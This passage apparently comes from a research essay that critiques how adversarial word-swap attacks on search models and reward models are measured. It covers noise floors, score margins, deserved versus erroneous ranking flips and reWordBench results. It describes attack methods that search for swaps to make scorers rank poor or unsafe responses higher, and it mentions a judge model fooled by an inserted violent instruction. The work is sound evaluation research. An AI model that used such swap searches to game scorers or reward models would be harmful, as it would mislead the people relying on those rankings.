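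This floor is an inference from the design of the test, since Tamber and colleagues do not report how many swaps were neutral or how far the scores moved. MacAvaney, Feldman and colleagues (2020) faced a similar problem in *ABNIRML*, a set of diagnostic tests for search models. They ruled out tests on pairs of paraphrases because each text is a paraphrase of the other, so nothing determines which should count as first.

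Adversarial training cannot easily get below the floor. For a misspelling, the scorer can avoid the penalty for a rise by giving misspelt text lower scores. But if both texts read naturally, either could have been the original, and the scorer would have to satisfy

$$s(q,x')\le s(q,x)\qquad\text{and}\qquad s(q,x)\le s(q,x').$$

Both hold only if the scores are equal. Training can make the difference tiny, but the test counts even a tiny rise as a failure.

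Tamber and colleagues also count any rise in score as a failure when they insert an unrelated sentence into a good response. Unlike an MLM swap, such a sentence should never improve the response, so the ideal failure rate is zero. Training on inserted content reduced the reward model's rate from 2.33% to 0.03%, but that training used the same kind of edit as the test, and no model was trained on MLM swaps. The high failure rate for MLM swaps could therefore reflect the floor, the lack of suitable training, or both.

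The height of the floor depends on how the test picks its swap, which the paper does not specify. If it tries $k$ neutral swaps and keeps the one with the highest score, and each is equally likely to raise or lower the score independently of the others, the failure rate is

$$1-\left(\tfrac12\right)^k.$$

That gives 50% for one swap, 75% for two and 94% for four. The long search tries sixteen variants per text, and at that number a sound scorer would fail almost every time.

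Two other effects could move the floor in opposite directions. An MLM swap may make the text slightly less natural, so a scorer that gives natural text higher scores would lower the score more often than raise it. The reward-model test uses only prompts on which every evaluated model scored the rejected responses below the chosen one. This selects for responses whose scores happen to be low for their quality, so a change in wording is more likely to raise the score than to lower it.

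### What a minimum margin changes

One remedy is to count a rise only if it exceeds a margin $\delta$:

$$s(q,x')-s(q,x)>\delta.$$

The next table uses invented numbers. It assumes that neutral swaps change the score by zero on average, and that swaps exploiting a real weakness raise it by 0.30 on average. For both kinds of swap, the changes are assumed to be normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.10.

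| Margin | Neutral swaps counted as failures | Real errors counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 0.05 | 31% | 99% |
| 0.10 | 16% | 98% |
| 0.20 | 2% | 84% |

A margin of 0.10 removes most of the false failures and almost none of the real ones. It can also show progress that the original test misses. If training halves the spread for neutral swaps to 0.05, their failure rate falls from 16% to 2% with the margin but stays at 50% without it.

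This matters for training on paraphrases, which penalises any difference in score between a text and its paraphrase, so it should shrink small random changes in score. This training generally helped little in the single-edit test, as expected if the changes became smaller but not less frequent. But the test's lack of a margin can't be the whole explanation, because medium-strength paraphrase training also barely slowed the long MLM searches on the retriever and reranker.

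Scorers use different scales, so each needs its own margin. MacAvaney and colleagues had each model rank 100 documents per query and set its margin to the median gap between neighbouring scores in the top ten. A score change larger than the margin would be enough to close at least half of these gaps.

They then tested whether models prefer sentences that fluent speakers had corrected. For EPIC, a search model based on BERT, 3,124 of 5,069 corrections (62%) changed the score by no more than the margin. Their overall result implies that EPIC preferred the corrected sentence in about three quarters of the remaining cases. Without a margin, the 62% would have counted as preferences for one version or the other.

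A failure rate close to 50% does not prove that the score changes are noise. In another test, MacAvaney and colleagues replaced relevant passages with the text of the query. EPIC scored the query text higher in 1,321 cases and lower in 1,129, with only 51 changes within the margin. Most of the changes were large, but the increases and decreases nearly cancelled out. A test should therefore report the sizes of the changes as well as their direction.

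Some errors also remain when only score changes larger than a set margin are counted. When MacAvaney and colleagues added a sentence from an irrelevant document to a relevant one, changes larger than the margin were more often increases than decreases for EPIC and rankers based on BERT and T5.

For a reward model, the score gap between the rejected and chosen responses is a natural scale for judging a swap's effect. Successful MLM attacks on the first reward model took about 45 steps, so each step closed roughly 2% of the gap on average, even though the search chose from up to 256 variants. A swap made without this selection would usually change the score by less. Many single-swap failures on that model may therefore be too small to affect a ranking, although the first few swaps in a search could contribute more than the average.

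### Noise, improvement and error

A score can rise after a swap for three reasons. Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the rejected response is "Sydney is certainly the capital of Australia".

| Swap | Effect on the response | How to read a higher score |
|---|---|---|
| certainly → definitely | Same meaning and quality | Noise, if the rise is small |
| Sydney → Canberra | Now correct | Deserved |
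| Sydney → Melbourne | Still wrong | Error |

All three new words fit the sentence, so an MLM could propose any of them. It might favour "Canberra", since that city appears most often in such sentences in its training data. That swap would correct the answer, but if the reward model then gave it a higher score, the attack would record the increase as a failure of the reward model.

Noise mainly affects the single-swap test, because the test counts every rise and one word rarely changes a long text much. Noise is less of a reason to dismiss a ranking flip. A long search can accumulate many small rises by keeping the best-scoring texts at each step, but if the final text is no better than the original and still moves above a much better one, the scorer has made an error, even if each rise was tiny.

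Real improvement in the text is more of a problem for long searches, because dozens of unrestricted swaps can turn one text into another. A good scorer also steers the search towards better texts by giving them higher scores. Even a perfect scorer could have an attack success rate above zero if the search produced a response that deserved to win.

Deserved flips should be rarer in search than in reward modelling. A passage deserves first place only if it is a better result than everything else in the collection or candidate list. A rejected response only has to become better than one chosen response, and changing a single name or number is sometimes enough.

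### The trees passage

After 113 MLM-guided swaps in the second half of the trees passage, the dense retriever ranked the passage first for the caffeine query. Only ten of the 50 words in that half remain in place, and most of them are function words such as "of" and "the". The new text mentions patients, sleep and muscles, and includes the phrase "rats rapidly begin craving coffee".

The passage is now partly about coffee and its effects on the body, so some rise in its score is reasonable. A generous assessor might raise its grade from 0 to 1 out of 3. However, the first half is still about trees, and nothing in the passage names caffeine or narcotics or covers how to classify either.

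The reranker's version comes closer to answering the question. After 128 swaps, it contains the warning that coffee users will "lose consciousness by sufficient coffee poisoning". This is relevant to whether caffeine acts like a narcotic, but it is garbled and misleading. Because a reranker scores relevance rather than truth, it might reasonably score this passage above the original, though not above a passage that answers the question.

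HotFlip's 40 swaps on the retriever also added words related to the query, but a reader can't learn anything from fragments such as "starbucks of their initial prescribed nm". The higher score is therefore much harder to defend than the MLM version's.

### The rejected response

In the reward-model example, which pairs a refusal with an unsafe eight-step guide, the attacks changed only the guide's text from step six onwards.

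The original instructions already included some warnings about misuse, but after 195 MLM-guided swaps, the warnings in the later steps are stronger. They tell the user to make the result "almost useless", describe sharing it as dangerous, and end with a garbled statement that the whole thing is not allowed. It would make sense for a reward model that favors safe responses to score this ending higher than the original.

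But the first five steps still give instructions for the unsafe result. A user could follow them and ignore the rest, so the refusal is still the better response. After 371 swaps, HotFlip's version keeps the same five steps and ends in fragments, and some of the original cautions are still recognisable.

A flip in ranking can be an error even if part of the rise in score is deserved. Suppose the refusal scores 2.0, the original instructions score −1.0 and the edited instructions score 2.1. If an ideal scorer would give the edited version 0.0, only one point of its 3.1-point rise is deserved. The edited version should still rank below the refusal, and would deserve to rank above it only if its ideal score were above 2.0.

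In all these examples, the texts remain poor answers and the flips are errors. Tamber and colleagues similarly argue, in general terms, that random or irrelevant text in a retrieved passage is "unwanted by definition". The argument is strong for texts like these, where the attacks left much of the original untouched, but weaker for a factual or mathematical response that one or two swaps could correct.

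Even when every flip is an error, swaps that partly improve the text can distort the step counts. They earn a deserved score increase, which leaves the attack a smaller gap to close by exploiting errors. This may partly explain why the MLM attack is faster than HotFlip on reward models.

### Checks that would separate the cases

The most direct check is to have people relabel the edited texts without telling them which ones an attack produced. For search, assessors could grade the edited passages on the original scale, mixed with unedited passages for the same query. For reward models, they could pick the better of the edited response and the originally chosen one. Neither task requires them to judge whether the edited text kept its meaning, which is a separate question.

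A few deserved flips could change which attack has the higher success rate. On the first reward model, the MLM attack flipped 298 responses and HotFlip flipped 286. If assessors found that 10% of the MLM flips and 1% of the HotFlip flips were deserved, about 268 and 283 errors would remain, and HotFlip would have the higher rate. These percentages are invented, but there are few enough comparisons for people to check them all. If assessors instead checked a random sample of 100 flips and found none deserved, they could be 95% confident that the true share was below about 3%.

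Language models could label more texts, but they can also be fooled. Tamber and colleagues describe an example in which GPT-5.1 gave the highest relevance grade to a medical passage with a violent instruction inserted at the start. They would have preferred a refusal or a lower grade.

A second check would use neutral swaps as a control. People could first approve word swaps that leave a particular text equally good, and the test could then measure how often each scorer raises its score after these swaps. If scores rose after 48% of neutral swaps and 55% of MLM swaps, only the difference of seven percentage points would need another explanation. The control must select swaps in the same way as the attack, so if the attack keeps the best of sixteen, for example, the control should too.

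Running the full search with only neutral swaps would show whether small random score increases can add up to a ranking flip. Any such flip would be an error if the swaps together did not improve the text.

Because the search stops at the first flip, the edited text may win by a tiny amount. Requiring a minimum margin here too would exclude near-ties, but the search would have to run longer to find out whether it could reach that margin.

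The strictest check counts only attacks whose edits all preserve the meaning. Such edits leave an irrelevant passage irrelevant and a wrong answer wrong. But preserving the meaning does not always preserve the correct label. Morris and colleagues give the example of changing "why" to "wherefore", which keeps the meaning but can change the correct label for a classifier that separates modern from early modern English. A clearer wording of the same answer may also deserve a higher reward.

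This rule would exclude most long attacks. Even if each swap had a 99% chance of preserving the meaning, independently of the others, all 113 swaps in the trees passage would preserve it only 32% of the time. The ratings Hauser and colleagues collected suggest the real chance is far lower.

The rule would also discard real errors. If an attack turned the trees passage into one about cars and it ranked first for the caffeine query, the ranking would still be wrong even though the meaning had changed. Counting only meaning-preserving attacks therefore gives roughly a minimum number of errors, and the ordinary success rate gives a maximum. Relabelling the edited texts would give an estimate between the two.

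### Starting from edits that should keep the ranking

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) began with 28 kinds of edit that should preserve the meaning of the responses, or at least their ranking, rather than searching for any edits that raise the score and judging them afterwards. They applied these edits to prompts and responses from RewardBench, an older version of the benchmark that Tamber and colleagues used. The edits include paraphrases, typos, extra quotation marks and changes to the format of mathematical answers.

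Most of the edits affect both responses to a prompt in the same way. With $y_w$ and $y_l$ for the better and worse response, and a tilde for the edited version, a robust reward model should satisfy

$$s(\tilde q,\tilde y_w)>s(\tilde q,\tilde y_l)\quad\text{whenever}\quad s(q,y_w)>s(q,y_l).$$

This design avoids the floor of the single-swap test, in which noise alone would make about half of the edits count as failures. Suppose the better response leads by 1.0 and each edit changes a score by random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The lead then varies with a standard deviation of about 0.14, so noise will almost never reverse the ranking. Noise still matters for near-ties, since a lead of 0.1 would reverse about 24% of the time.

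Editing both responses also helps when the edit slightly changes their quality. For example, quotation marks around a response may make its style worse, but they affect both responses, so the better one should still win.

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues tested ten leading models and found large drops in accuracy across model types and sizes. Some errors came from the format of mathematical answers. In RewardBench, correct solutions always put the final number in a box, while incorrect ones put it under a heading. When the researchers swapped the formats, one model's accuracy fell from above 95% to 73%, so it had partly learned to recognise the format.

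They also trained one reward model in the ordinary way and another with an extra penalty for scoring a response differently from its paraphrase. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost after the edits.

| Part of the benchmark | Ordinary: paraphrases | Ordinary: other edits | Extra penalty: paraphrases | Extra penalty: other edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 5.0 | 15.9 | 1.4 | 8.3 |
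| Difficult chat | 6.6 | 17.1 | 6.4 | 8.9 |
| Safety | 11.8 | 9.1 | 3.9 | 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 4.9 | 21.9 | 5.5 | 16.6 |

The ordinary model's losses on paraphrases are much smaller than the success rates of swap attacks, which exceed 90% on the first reward model. This gap does not show that most swap attacks are invalid, because only the swaps came from a search for the scorer's weaknesses.

In *reWordBench*, training on paraphrases also helped with most other kinds of edit. Similar training gave little protection in the experiments of Tamber and colleagues, which used a search to find the remaining weaknesses. The lack of a search in *reWordBench* may also explain this difference, though the studies' different models and training data may have contributed.

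The ranking test misses some changes that could matter during RLHF. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues found that edits could change the rewards drastically even when the better response still ranked higher. Because the language model learns from the size of the rewards, such changes could make its training less stable.

Their edits also need checking. They concede that the paraphrases are not strictly guaranteed to keep the same meaning, although they looked reasonable in a small manual check. For some other edits, they required a sentence similarity of at least 0.7, but Chiang and Lee found that texts can reach that level even after several random word replacements. In one example, converting text to speech and back changed the answer "Dolphin and shark" to "Dolphin in Shark". The prompt had asked for two animals, so the edit damaged the correct response and may have changed which response was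 better. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), which uses the benchmark to compare later reward models, nevertheless describes the edits as "innocuous changes".

Researchers could combine the two approaches by running the beam search only on edits that people have judged to leave a response no better. This would still target the scorer's worst errors, as a swap attack does, but a flip would be much stronger evidence of an error because the edits should not have improved the rejected response.
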